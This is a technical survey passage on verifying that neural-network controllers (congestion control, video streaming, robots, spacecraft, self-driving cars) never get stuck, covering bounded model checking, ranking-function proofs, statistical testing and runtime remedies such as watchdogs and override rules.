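| Aurora | Never raises its rate under excellent conditions | Found with k = 2 |
| Aurora | Never lowers its rate despite heavy loss | None found up to k = 8; k = 9 and 10 timed out |
| Pensieve | Stays at the lowest quality on a fast connection | Found for every k from 2 to 8 |
| Pensieve | Stays above the lowest quality on a slow connection | None found for k from 2 to 8 |

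The Custard search for a history that reproduces itself took about a minute per query and found no violation, even when it allowed small differences between the sending and receiving rates. This is good evidence that the network cannot freeze on a single input. But with k = 2, the search could not detect a longer loop, such as one that alternates between two low rates.

Aurora receives the last ten values of three statistics: the delay compared with the lowest delay so far, the trend in the delay, and the number of packets sent for each packet that arrives. None of these is the sending rate, so Aurora's input can stay the same while its rate falls. In the violation that Eliyahu and colleagues found, Aurora kept lowering its rate under excellent conditions until it reached the minimum, then stayed there. Sending less on an uncongested link keeps the delay low and avoids loss, so slowing down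 helps preserve the input that makes Aurora slow down.

The search for a constant rate found nothing because it required Aurora's output to be exactly zero, but in this failure the output was a command to slow down. Checking only for a constant rate would therefore have missed the problem.

The time needed for the queries about heavy loss grew quickly with k, from seconds for k up to 3, to minutes for k from 4 to 6, to hours for k = 7 and 8. At k = 9 and 10, the queries reached the 24-hour limit.

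Pensieve needed a different formula because its input counts down the video chunks left to download, so no state can repeat. Eliyahu and colleagues instead looked for a run whose later states were all bad, starting just after the first four-second chunk had arrived at the second-lowest quality. The longest violation was in a 36-second video, where every later chunk had the lowest quality although the downloads were fast enough for a higher one. This shows a lack of progress over a fixed time, but not a permanent failure.

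They suspect that the reward caused this behavior, because it heavily penalized pauses in playback and gave relatively little incentive to use spare capacity. More training did not help. When they repeated the checks during training, Aurora satisfied some of the properties after the first of seven episodes and never satisfied the others. Pensieve showed a similar pattern over ten episodes.

The tested networks differed somewhat from the originals. Custard and Aurora used a smooth function that Marabou could not handle, so the researchers replaced it with ReLUs and retrained the networks, which obtained similar rewards. The original Pensieve produces probabilities for the available qualities, but the tested version always chose the most likely one. A controller that sometimes chose at random might leave the lowest quality by chance. The tests also left out the hand-written rules that some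 systems of this kind use to override the network when it makes a poor choice.

When the exact successor rule is too complicated, whiRL allows some transitions that could never happen. A violation it finds might be impossible in practice, so someone has to check it in a simulator or on the real system. If the search finds no violation, the result is still valid for that k, because the search covered every real run and some impossible ones. Eliyahu and colleagues also point out that the method cannot find endless runs that never repeat a state, such as the vehicle circling its goal.

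### Robots that turn on the spot

Some of these loops do occur on real machines. For *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues trained 780 networks to steer a small wheeled robot to a target without a map. Each succeeded at least 96% of the time in training. The networks had two layers of 16 neurons and received the target's direction and distance, plus seven laser readings of the distance to the nearest obstacle. At each step, the robot could move forward or turn 30 degrees left or right.

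Without a map, Amir and colleagues could not compute what the robot would sense after moving forward, so they searched only for loops in which the robot turns in place. Each turn was 30 degrees, the same as the angle between neighboring lasers, so it shifted the readings by one place and added only one new reading. A left turn followed by a right turn brings back the original readings, as do 12 turns in the same direction.

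| Training algorithm | Networks that can alternate left and right forever | Completed searches that found endless full turns |
|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 of 260 | 44.8% |
| Reinforce | 145 of 260 | 30.7% |
| PPO | 214 of 260 | 12.4% |

Of the 780 networks, 619 (79%) could alternate forever. The search excluded situations with obstacles on every side, so the robot always had somewhere to go, and the policy itself caused the traps. Tests on a physical robot confirmed the behavior. In one simulated example, adding an obstacle 30 degrees to the robot's left changed its input enough to break the loop, and the robot then reached the target.

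The search considers every combination of readings, however unusual, so these results do not mean that 79% of the robots would get stuck in ordinary use. The high success rates suggest that the networks rarely met the bad combinations in training. An engineer could still use the results to choose among networks with nearly equal scores. When Amir and colleagues also checked for collisions, only two of the 780 networks passed all six tests.

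They also found direct evidence that further training can add a trap. They saved five versions of each network at different stages of training and checked whether each version could turn in full circles forever, to the left or to the right. In 21 cases among the DDQN networks, an earlier version had no such loop but a later one did. The same happened in ten cases for Reinforce and one for PPO.

Searches for alternating loops usually took minutes, while searches for full turns usually took hours, and about 29% of the full-turn searches reached the 12-hour limit. A robot that travels back and forth between two blocked doorways would be even harder to analyze, because the search would have to represent the building as well as the network.

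### How large a system can the search handle?

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) also applies the search to networks with internal memory. It looks for a "lasso", a run that enters a loop without reaching a good state. For a recurrent network, a run counts as a loop only if the network's memory and the state of its surroundings both repeat.

They trained recurrent networks to swing up a pendulum and checked runs of up to 20 steps, with a time limit of 10,000 seconds. For a network with one layer of 20 units, the four checks took between 36 minutes and almost two hours. For a network with two layers of ten units, three of the four timed out. At the simulator's usual step size, 20 steps cover only one second of motion. A 20-step search would miss loops like the ones Cyranka and colleagues proved to exist for the pendulum, which were 28 to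 38 steps long.

Hosseini and colleagues also checked a larger network, with two layers of 32 units, for a simulated lunar lander. Checking whether the lander's tilt was within a limit at the tenth step took seven to nine minutes, compared with 23 to 37 minutes for the previous method. This check covers only ten steps, which makes it easier than searching for an endless loop. They proved that, for this class of systems, no algorithm can answer every question that covers an unlimited number of steps.

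Hosseini and colleagues' published pseudocode can report a loop that does not exist, because it reports a lasso whenever the same state is reachable at two different times, even in different runs. Suppose a counter starts at either 0 or 1 and rises by one at each step. It can be at 1 at the start of one run and after one step of another, but no run ever repeats a state. The program has to require that a single run returns to the same state, as their written definition does.

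Another method can handle much larger networks because it treats the network as a black box. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) begin with a starting state, describe it to a language model, ask for an action, and add every state that the action could lead to to a map. They repeat this for each new state until no more appear, so the map covers the whole closed loop from the starting state. This works for models with billions of parameters, but only if the task has few enough states to list. One of their test tasks was a frozen lake with 16 squares.

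With such a map, a computer can find stuck states by marking the good states, then repeatedly marking any state that can lead to a marked one. Any state still unmarked at the end is stuck. This is stronger evidence than a single loop, because no event in the model of the environment can free the controller from an unmarked state. The invented sender has 11 possible rates, each with or without loss, so there are at most 22³, or 10,648, windows of three. A computer could check all of them almost instantly.

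Gross and colleagues used their maps to calculate the probability of reaching particular states, such as a taxi running out of fuel, but did not look for stuck states. They also gave the model only the current state, so their method would not find loops caused by repeated text in an agent's transcript.

There is no agreed record for the largest system of this kind. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) report that checks covering many steps of a closed loop still have no standard benchmarks. They identify scalability as the main bottleneck and list recurrent memory, long runs and rare events among the open problems.

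Checking a single decision scales much better, and it is enough to find inputs on which a controller freezes. Some methods map the whole region of inputs that produce an unwanted action. Marzari and colleagues report one comparison in which an exact map for a small aircraft collision-avoidance network took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method covered about 90% of the region in 0.3 seconds. These tests concerned unsafe actions, but an engineer could use a similar map of freezing inputs to measure how large a trap is.

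### Guiding a simulation towards failure

If a controller is too large for an exhaustive search, engineers can still run it in a simulator and use the results to choose the next test. This can find failures in very large networks, but it cannot show that there are none.

Falsification starts with a requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what must always or eventually happen. It turns the requirement into a score that measures the margin by which a run satisfies it. An optimization program then changes the starting state or the disturbances to lower the score until a run violates the requirement.

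Suppose the invented sender must exceed a rate of 10 within three steps after an outage. The score is the highest rate in those three steps minus 10, so a score of zero is a violation. If outages begin when the rate is 80, the scores are:

| Length of outage | Score with a three-step deadline | Score with a 100-step deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 5 steps | 20 | 100 |
| 6 steps | 10 | 100 |
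| 7 steps | 0 | 0 |

With the three-step deadline, the score falls as outages get longer, so the program can use it to search for the stuck state. The score gives no such guidance with the 100-step deadline, because it stays at 100 until the sender gets stuck. A strict deadline can therefore help find a permanent failure, but a run that misses it needs a further check to show that the sender never recovers.

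The evolutionary search for bad pendulum runs also used a score, the total penalty, as a guide, and it led to proofs of permanent loops. But guided searches can miss failures. Amir and colleagues compared their exhaustive search with a method that repeatedly adjusts the robot's input in the direction most likely to cause a collision. The exhaustive search found violations in 2,126 cases and the guided method in 1,421, about a third fewer.

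Fuzz testing generates many varied tests by changing earlier ones. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, starts with a sequence of actions that solves the task. It then changes individual sequences or joins parts of two, and favors those that reach new states or come closer to solving the task. MDPFuzz, which *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes, varies the starting conditions and measures how unusual the resulting sequence of states is. It can test networks of any size or internal structure.

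A tester also needs to know whether a poor result was the controller's fault. One way to check is the comparison with easier states that Eniser and colleagues used during training. In their lunar landing task, it revealed mistakes even in the group of controllers with the highest scores. Detecting a stuck controller would also require a separate check for a loop.

Fuzzers can also miss late failures by ending tests early to save time. According to *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), SeqDivFuzz stops a test if it predicts that the sequence of states will not add variety. If a fuzzer based that prediction on the sender's unchanging normal cycle, it might stop the run before the outage that traps the sender.

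### Making rare events happen more often

Rare-event simulation estimates how often a failure happens, without running thousands of uneventful episodes. One method, importance splitting, saves runs that have moved closer to failure and continues several copies of each. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) describes an importance function that assigns higher numbers to states from which the rare event is more likely.

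For the invented sender, suppose 10% of episodes have an outage, the rate falls to 50 in 10% of those, and the sender gets stuck in 10% of the episodes that reach 50. The overall chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. An engineer could estimate it in three rounds:

1. Run 1,000 episodes and save the state at the start of each outage, which gives about 100 states.
2. Start 1,000 runs from those states and save the state whenever the rate falls to 50, which again gives about 100.
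3. Start 1,000 runs from these new states and count how many get stuck, which should be about 100.

Ordinary simulation would need about 100,000 episodes to produce 100 stuck senders. The 100 failures from splitting give somewhat less information than 100 independent ones, because many share the same early history. The copies need some randomness after each split, such as in the length of the outage, or they would all end the same way.

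The saved states must include everything that affects the chance of failure. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* notes that some earlier methods are ineffective when a failure depends on an unlikely timing of events, as the sender's does. It derives an importance function that accounts for timers, but tests the method on formal models instead of learned controllers. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) stresses that efficiency also depends strongly on where the engineer places the levels at which runs split.

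Importance sampling instead makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose 1 real outage in 100 is long enough to trap the sender, but the simulator makes half of all outages that long. Each failure then has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. If 500 of 1,000 simulated outages trap the sender, the estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.02/1,000, or 1%, which matches the real rate.

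*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) points out that the changed simulator must still be able to produce every kind of failure. If it never produces a dangerous type of outage, the estimate leaves out those failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) first searches for regions where failures are likely, then draws extra starting states from them while continuing to sample from the ordinary distribution. Including the ordinary samples limits the weights, so a few unusual runs cannot dominate the estimate. For instance, if half the samples come from the ordinary distribution, no sample can have a weight above 2.

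An engineer could combine these methods with a search for loops. Bounded model checking might show that the sender is stuck at 10, 10 and 10, but not how often it gets there. The engineer could then estimate the chance of reaching that state from normal operation, using the distance from it as the importance function.

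## Can a controller be proved never to get stuck?

An engineer can prove that a controller will never get stuck if the controller is small and the engineer has an exact model of its surroundings. Researchers have proved liveness for networks with up to a few hundred neurons, mostly in systems that can be described with a handful of numbers. Unlike the bounded searches in the previous section, these proofs cover runs of every length.

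### Counting down to the good state

A ranking function V gives each state a number. It proves liveness if it is never negative and falls by at least a fixed amount ε at every step outside the good set. After n such steps from a state s, V has fallen by at least nε. Since it started at V(s) and can't go below zero, the run must reach the good set within about V(s)/ε steps.

The previous section's thermostat network had two stuck states, at 25°F and about 41.7°F. Suppose the room starts between 42°F and 64°F, and any temperature within one degree of 65°F counts as good. Let V be the number of degrees between the room and 65°F. The room warms most slowly at 42°F, where it gains 0.3 degrees per step, so ε is 0.3. From 42°F, V starts at 23, and the proof guarantees a good temperature within 77 steps, although the room actually takes nine.

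No ranking function V exists if the starting range includes 41.7°F, because the next state there is the same state and V would have to be smaller than itself. A ranking function also rules out cycles, since V would have to fall at every step and still return to its starting value. It rules out wandering forever without repeating a state, because V cannot keep falling by ε forever.

ε must be fixed because a controller can get closer to its target at every step and still never reach it. Suppose that at every step a spacecraft halves its distance to a point one metre short of its target. Its distance to the target always falls, but by less each time, so it never gets within one metre of it.

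If a deterministic controller always reaches the good set, a ranking function must exist, because the number of steps left is one. The difficulty is finding a ranking function that a computer can check. Failing to find one doesn't show that the controller gets stuck.

### Ruling out long bad stretches

Another method, k-induction, needs no ranking function. It searches for any k successive states that are all outside the good set:

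∃ x₁, …, xₖ : ⋀ᵢ₌₁…ₖ₋₁ T(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) ∧ ⋀ᵢ₌₁…ₖ ¬G(xᵢ)

As in the search for loops, T means that one state can follow another and G means that a state is good. Here the sequence can start anywhere and doesn't have to repeat a state. If no such sequence exists, no run can go k steps without a good state. If one exists, the result is inconclusive, because real runs might never reach its states. The engineer can then try a larger k.

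An engineer could repair the invented sender by making it raise its rate whenever its last three entries show no loss. On a link that has stopped losing data, the last loss would then affect at most three decisions, so the fourth must be a rise. No four successive states can pass without a rise, so the proof succeeds with k = 4. With the original rule, no k is large enough, because the stuck window of 10, 10 and 10 repeats forever. Even if the sender couldn't get stuck there, the window of 50, 50 and 50 would block the proof until the engineer proved that the sender can't reach it.

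Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added k-induction to the tool whiRL and called the result whiRL 2.0. They tested it on Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM, a network that assigns computing jobs to processors and memory.

| Controller | Requirement | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Eventually raises its rate if conditions stay excellent | Proved with k = 2 | A few seconds |
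| Aurora | Eventually lowers its rate if conditions stay poor | Proved with k = 5 | About 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve | Lowers the video quality before a slow download ends | Proved with k = 1 | About 20 minutes |
| DeepRM | Prefers to wait when no processors or memory are free | Refuted without k-induction | A few seconds |

Only the Aurora results concern liveness, since Pensieve's video downloads always end and the DeepRM requirement is about a single decision. The Pensieve proof also assumes that each four-second chunk takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. For DeepRM, Amir and colleagues proved that when the queue contains identical jobs, the network always ranks starting the second job above waiting, however busy the machines are.

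The k = 5 proof shows the advantage of induction. The earlier bounded search for the same kind of failure took hours at k = 8 and could not rule out longer loops.

The k = 2 proof is harder to interpret, because Eliyahu and colleagues had found a violation in which Aurora kept lowering its rate under excellent conditions. Repeating that state would give a bad sequence of any length, so the two results can't both be right for the same network, conditions and definition of "good". Amir and colleagues don't explain the difference. The two teams may have used different networks or encoded the requirement differently, so an engineer should find out why the results differ before relying on the proof.

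Mandal and colleagues combined the two methods on their docking spacecraft. The natural choice for V was the distance to the target, measured as horizontal plus vertical distance. But the craft sometimes moved away before turning back, so this distance didn't always fall. They instead proved that within k steps, either the distance or the speed falls by at least ε. The proof covered positions up to 25 metres from the target in each direction, which they divided into 71 regions. The value of k ranged from 1 to 12 depending on the region, and each region took between 0.02 seconds and 72 minutes to prove.

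This rules out hovering, because a motionless craft can't get closer to its target or slow down. It also shows that the craft must eventually move towards the target, since its speed can't fall forever. But it doesn't prove that the craft arrives, because the craft could follow a closed loop in which it gets closer while speeding up, then slows down while moving away.

Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2026) explain in *Vector Certificates for ω-regular Specifications* how to combine several measures correctly. At least one measure must fall between any earlier state and any later one, not only between neighboring states. A closed loop fails this test because the craft returns to the same distance and speed. Functions that examine pairs of states this way are called closure certificates.

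The spacecraft proof also required a different controller. The original network had two layers of 256 neurons, and the search found counterexamples for every k that Mandal and colleagues tried. They reduced each layer to 20 neurons and changed the reward to favor more direct routes.

### Training a proof together with the controller

A second neural network can represent V. In their other spacecraft paper, Mandal and colleagues trained it together with the controller to produce a Lyapunov barrier certificate. The name combines Lyapunov functions, which fall as a system approaches its goal, with barrier functions, which separate safe states from unsafe ones. The certificate has three conditions:

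- V is at most β in every starting state.
- V is at least α, a number greater than β, in every unsafe state.
- Wherever V is at most β and the craft has not reached its goal, V falls by at least ε at the next step.

Together, these conditions guarantee that V never rises to α, so the craft avoids unsafe states on its way to the goal. V can be negative here, as long as it has a lower limit.

The training repeats a cycle:

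1. Train both networks on sample states until none of the samples breaks a condition.
2. Use Marabou to search the whole range of states for a counterexample.
3. If it finds one, add nearby states to the training data and return to step 1.
4. If it finds none, the proof is complete.

The final check covers every state in the range, so the proof doesn't depend on how well the samples were chosen. The cycle can also remove a trap, because it changes the controller as well as V.

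The controller had two layers of 20 neurons and V had two layers of 30. With a limit of 12 hours per attempt, the basic method succeeded once in 25 attempts. In that attempt, the craft started within one metre of the target in each direction. Mandal and colleagues then made training easier by fixing V at −10 in the goal and 1.2 in unsafe states, so the network didn't have to learn those values. With this change, all five attempts succeeded for starts within two metres, and two of five succeeded for starts within three metres. None succeeded for starts within four or five metres.

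To cover starts farther away, they built a chain of controllers, each with its own certificate. One controller brings the craft into the region that the next certificate covers, where the next controller takes over. With five links, the proof covered starts up to 11 metres away in each direction, while the original docking task starts as far as 150 metres away. The fastest chain took about 5.7 hours to train and prove, and all five attempts at the last link succeeded.

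The certificate also sets only a loose limit on how long docking can take. Mandal and colleagues set ε to one ten-millionth, so V could take ten million steps to fall by 1. In their earlier simulations, controllers with at least 16 neurons per layer docked in 50 to 59 steps on average.

### What "with probability 1" means

Random disturbances such as wind or sensor noise can make V rise at some steps, even if the controller is working well. A ranking supermartingale therefore only has to fall on average. If x' is the next state, the condition outside the good set is

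E[V(x')] ≤ V(x) − ε,

where E is the average over the possible disturbances. If V is never negative, the system reaches the good set with probability 1, and the average wait is at most V(s)/ε. Suppose V starts at 10 and each step lowers it by 1 with a 60% chance or raises it by 1 with a 40% chance. It falls by 0.2 per step on average, so the average wait to reach zero is 50 steps.

"With probability 1" means that the runs that never arrive have a total probability of zero. It doesn't set a deadline for any particular run or guarantee a finite average wait. The invented language-model agent described earlier has a 1/2 chance of escaping its loop on the first step, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on. Its chance of still looping after n steps is 1/(n + 1), which falls toward zero, so it escapes with probability 1. But its average wait is the sum of these chances, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without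 limit.

A bound on the average wait is more useful. If the average is at most 50 steps, at most 10% of runs can take 500 steps or more. To guarantee that long delays are rarer than this, an operator needs a further proof about deadlines.

*Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) proved that controllers can meet a stronger requirement, that the system eventually enters the good region and stays there. Earlier methods assumed that the system could never leave the region once inside, which is unrealistic for a balanced pendulum because a disturbance can always push it away from upright.

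Their stabilizing ranking supermartingale requires V to fall on average outside a core part of the good region, where V is at most M. It also requires V to be well above M everywhere outside the region. If one step can raise V by at most c, V must be at least M + c + δ outside. A system that has reached the core then leaves the good region with a probability of at most

p = (M + c) / (M + c + δ).

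If M = 1, c = 1 and δ = 2, p is one half. The chance of leaving and returning 20 times is then below one in a million, and the chance of doing so forever is zero. The same function also bounds the average time the system spends outside the good region.

Ansaripour and colleagues used the same cycle of training and checking on two systems with two variables each. The controllers and certificates each had two layers of 128 neurons. A simple linear system took 61 minutes and a pendulum took 44. The time to check a certificate grows in proportion to the size of the controller, but it grows exponentially with the number of variables because the method checks V on a grid. A grid with 2,000 points along each axis has four million points for two variables, and would have 16 trillion for the spacecraft's four.

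### Returning to the good state again and again

The spacecraft's certificate guarantees only that the spacecraft reaches its goal once. It sets no condition on what happens next, so the spacecraft could drift away and never return. That may be acceptable for docking, but a delivery robot has to keep returning to its charger.

Proving this requires only a small change. Oumer and colleagues describe a Büchi ranking function, which must fall by a fixed amount at every step outside the good set but can rise inside it. For the robot, V could be the number of steps to the charger. It falls to zero on the way there, rises when the robot leaves for another delivery, and then must fall again. The proof must also show that the robot never leaves the region where these conditions hold.

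Some requirements depend on past events that may not be visible in the controller's current state. For example, "every request eventually gets an answer" depends on whether a request is still waiting. Temporal logic can express these requirements, and a computer can translate their violations into an automaton, a small machine that follows the run and tracks the relevant history. A run violates the requirement if it can make the automaton visit certain marked states infinitely often.

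The automaton can pick out one request and be in a marked state at every step until that request is answered. The certificate must never rise and must fall whenever the automaton is in a marked state. It can fall only finitely many times, so no request can wait forever.

*Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) uses one network for this entire proof. The states where the network's output is at most a threshold κ form a region that includes every state the system can reach. Within this region, the output is also the countdown. A trap that the system can't reach therefore doesn't block this proof, whereas the window of 50, 50 and 50 blocked the proof for the sender.

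The method was tested on 634 tasks. On tasks that combined safety and liveness, it was faster than the leading tools in 61% of cases, and at least 100 times faster in 43%. On tasks with liveness alone, it was faster in 66%. However, the systems being verified were digital circuits, not learned controllers, and the neural network served as the proof that a circuit was correct.

Two other papers extend these proofs to random systems. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first certificates showing that a general temporal-logic requirement holds with at least a given probability, such as 99%. This is useful when disturbances make probability 1 impossible. The paper's automated method works when polynomials can describe both the system and the controller.

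Abate, Contro and colleagues found in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) that reinforcement learning could produce part of the proof as a by-product. They considered requirements of the form "if A happens infinitely often, so does B". For a car, A could be standing at a junction and B could be moving. In one of their designs, the reward is 1 whenever B happens, or once neither A nor B can happen again. Many training algorithms already estimate a policy's value, which is its expected discounted total reward. Subtracting this value from the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, gives a certificate if the controller meets the requirement and the average wait is bounded.

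But discounting can make this certificate hard to check. If the average wait can be as long as H steps, the guaranteed fall is (1 − γ)γ^(H−1). With γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, that is about 0.0000004, so even a tiny error in a learned value could invalidate the proof. Abate and colleagues tested the idea on small grid worlds, where they could calculate the values directly instead of learning them.

### Checking larger networks

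A computer can speed up the checking by examining whole ranges of states at once. In the thermostat example, V falls at each step by the heating minus the heat loss. Between 42°F and 50°F, the heating is between 2 and 10 degrees and the loss is between 1.7 and 2.5. Subtracting the greatest loss from the least heating gives −0.5, so this check is inconclusive. If the computer splits the range at 43°F, the worst cases for the two parts are 0.2 and 0.5, both positive, which proves that V falls everywhere in the range.

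*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do this for neural controllers. The program alpha-beta-CROWN calculates guaranteed linear bounds on how much V changes, then splits any region where the bounds are inconclusive. It can process tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics processor. Li and colleagues say older methods typically scale poorly because they make little use of such parallel computing. But a region can still be undecided when time runs out, and systems with many variables may need an enormous number of splits.

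Size therefore remains a serious limit. Amir and colleagues chose network controllers partly because they are fairly small and partly because each input has a clear meaning. Controllers that use camera images are much harder to verify, because an engineer would have to define "a clear lane ahead" in terms of pixels, and the model would have to describe which images could follow each action. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes certificates that a network can learn from data when the system's equations are unknown, but it reports that these methods are mainly for single systems with relatively few variables and do not apply directly to large networks of connected systems.

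### When the proof is correct but the controller still fails

A proof applies to a model of the surroundings, and the real surroundings may differ. The thermostat proof holds for an outdoor temperature of 25°F. At 43°F indoors, the network adds three degrees per step and the room loses 1.8, so it warms up. If the temperature outside drops to 0°F, the room loses 4.3 degrees per step and cools down until the heating turns off. The proof no longer applies, even though it contains no mistake. An engineer can extend it by requiring V to fall for every outdoor temperature in a range, but no V will work if the range includes temperatures at which the room gets stuck.

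The spacecraft proofs use a linear approximation of orbital motion and assume that the craft knows its exact position and speed. Such details can matter, as Cyranka and colleagues found that changing how the pendulum simulator calculated each step was enough to create a permanent loop.

A proof can also use a definition of "good" that is too broad. In the pendulum experiment by Ansaripour and colleagues, the state space covers angles and velocities from −3 to 3, and every state counts as good except those in two thin boxes in opposite corners, which take up less than 2% of the space. A motionless pendulum 2.5 radians (about 143 degrees) from upright therefore counts as good. The learned certificate identifies a smaller region where the pendulum eventually settles, but the stated requirement alone doesn't guarantee that the pendulum ends up near upright.

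## What can free a stuck controller while it is running?

Most large networks have no proof that they will never get stuck, so engineers also add remedies that act while the controller is running. They can set a timer that intervenes after a long stop, add rules that replace some of the network's actions, make some actions random, or hand control to another program or a person. Any of these can free a stuck controller, but they can also disturb one that is working properly, and some can get stuck themselves.

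### Watchdogs and creep rules

A watchdog is a separate rule that intervenes when the controller has made no progress for a set time T. It replaces the requirement that a car eventually moves with a stricter one, that it moves within T seconds. A car can miss this deadline without being stuck, so a watchdog will sometimes intervene when the car is right to wait.

Suppose each of 1,000 cars makes 200 proper stops a day. Of these stops, 40% last more than 20 seconds, 5% more than a minute and 0.1% more than three minutes.

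| T | Proper waits interrupted per day | Shortest time a stuck car blocks the road |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 80,000 | 20 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 10,000 | 60 seconds |
| 180 seconds | 200 | 180 seconds |

The best choice depends on what the watchdog does. If it calls a remote worker, 10,000 interruptions a day means about seven calls a minute. If it only makes the car edge forward after checking that the road is clear, the same number might be acceptable.

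The 55-second timer in *TransFuser* is set longer than the expected wait at a red light. When it runs out, the car aims for a speed of 4 metres per second for 1.5 seconds, so it creeps forward about six metres at most. The network then receives a speed above zero as input, which may be enough to break the link between standing still and not accelerating.

In *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*, Shu, Hong and Guo (2026) measured what creeping achieves. They started with a camera-only relative of TransFuser that often had the opposite of the inertia problem. When no vehicle was visible ahead, it tended to pull away before the human driver in the recording did. They added a few safeguards, including a rule that kept a stopped car in place. Crashes and road departures fell, but the average score also fell because held cars lagged behind when the human driver moved off.

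They then let a held car creep forward by up to 3.5 metres, as long as a separate detector kept reporting at least eight metres of free road. Across 541 simulated starts from rest, the mean score rose from 0.539 to 0.686 out of 1. The score improved in 232 cases and fell in none. A following car ran into the held car in 39 cases, down from 76, although the following cars were replaying recorded drives and could not react. Each simulation lasted only five seconds, and a hand-written rule caused the standstill, so these results don't show how often creeping would free a car that a network had stopped permanently.

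A watchdog could be more accurate if it also checked whether the car had a reason to wait. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) uses such a test to count stalled cars. A stop doesn't count as a stall if the human driver in the recording also stopped, if another road user is blocking the way, or if the car is waiting just before a stop line. This rule matched manual inspection in 47 of 48 cases. A car on the road has no human recording to compare with, but it could check the other two conditions.

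Even so, an apparently clear road doesn't always mean a car should go. Shu and colleagues examined 1,426 recorded moments when a car was stationary with no red light on its route and no vehicle within 15 metres. In about half of them, the human driver remained stopped for at least another 5.5 seconds. A watchdog can also share the network's mistakes. If both rely on the same false detection of a pedestrian, the watchdog will classify the stop as justified.

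How a watchdog measures progress also affects which failures it catches. Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen (2026), in *CRRL*, count a simulated car as stalled after more than 50 steps below 0.5 km/h, and reset the counter when its speed exceeds 2 km/h. This rule would miss a car that kept rolling back and forth at 3 km/h. A watchdog could instead record the shortest remaining distance to the destination so far, and reset its timer only when the car gets closer than that. This would also catch a robot that travels between two blocked doorways, but it might interrupt a long detour.

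Designers must make a similar choice for software agents. A watchdog could count how often an agent repeats a command and gets the same result, but it might interrupt an agent that is right to check a long download 50 times, and miss a stuck agent that words each useless attempt differently. Counting completed parts of the task would avoid both problems, if the task has parts that a program can check.

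### Override rules

An override rule checks the network's input and proposed action, and replaces the action under certain conditions. The job scheduler DeepRM, for example, has a rule that stops the network from assigning processors to jobs that don't exist. Most override rules enforce safety, but Katz (2020), in *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling*, showed how they can also make a controller try a different action. Katz's rule counts how many times in a row the network has chosen the same action. After three times, say, it blocks that action once, and the controller takes the network's next-highest-scoring action instead.

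Katz wrote a version for the congestion controller Custard that acts after ten rounds with identical inputs and outputs. On the invented sender, this rule would never interrupt the normal cycle, because the rate changes at every step of that cycle. In the stuck state, it would block "hold" after ten rounds. If the sender's second choice is "raise", the rate goes to 20 and the sender recovers. If its second choice is "lower", the rate stays at the floor of 10 and the rule keeps firing without effect. Forcing a different action therefore helps only if that action changes the state in a useful way.

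The rule also causes data loss when holding is correct. If the link's capacity really is 10, each forced rise to 20 loses data, and the sender needs three more steps before the loss leaves its window. With ten rounds of holding in between, it would lose data in 1 step out of 14. On a real link, the rule might never fire, because small variations in the measurements could keep the inputs from being identical for ten rounds.

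Wei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, objected that some requirements are hard to express as override rules. For example, they argued that it is unclear how correcting individual decisions could ensure that a scheduler never leaves a job waiting forever. They also pointed out that override rules slow a system down and that engineers have to keep them consistent with the network.

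Suppose a large job needs all ten processors, but small jobs keep arriving and at least one processor is always busy. Each decision to start a small job on a free processor is reasonable, because the large job could not start at that moment anyway. A rule could help the large job, but it would have to track how long the job has waited and then, over many decisions, hold back every small job until all ten processors are free.

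Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss (2024), in *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive*, found the same weakness in the rule-based method that Katz used. In their example, at least three freight trains and three maintenance trains must use a railway crossing. After each freight train, one rule blocks the next until a maintenance train has passed. If all three maintenance trains go first, one freight train can follow, but the second waits forever, even though every step obeyed the rules. They mark states in which a task must still finish, then use a search or reinforcement learning to choose events that don't leave any task unfinished forever. Katz's counter makes this unnecessary by setting a deadline of n rounds, much as a watchdog does.

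Wei and colleagues propose instead to retrain a network until a verifier confirms that it meets its requirements. But their system only supports requirements on the network's outputs for given inputs, not on what happens over a long run, so it doesn't solve the scheduling problem either.

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct method. A program first analyzes a map of all possible moves to find those that lead towards the required outcome. While the controller runs, the program shifts the controller's action probabilities towards these moves. An operator can adjust the strength of the shift, for example to send a robot to its charger urgently when its battery is low. The program requires no information about how the controller works or how likely each outcome is, but it does require the map. Such a map is practical for the simulated grid robot in the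 paper's experiments, but none exists for city traffic.

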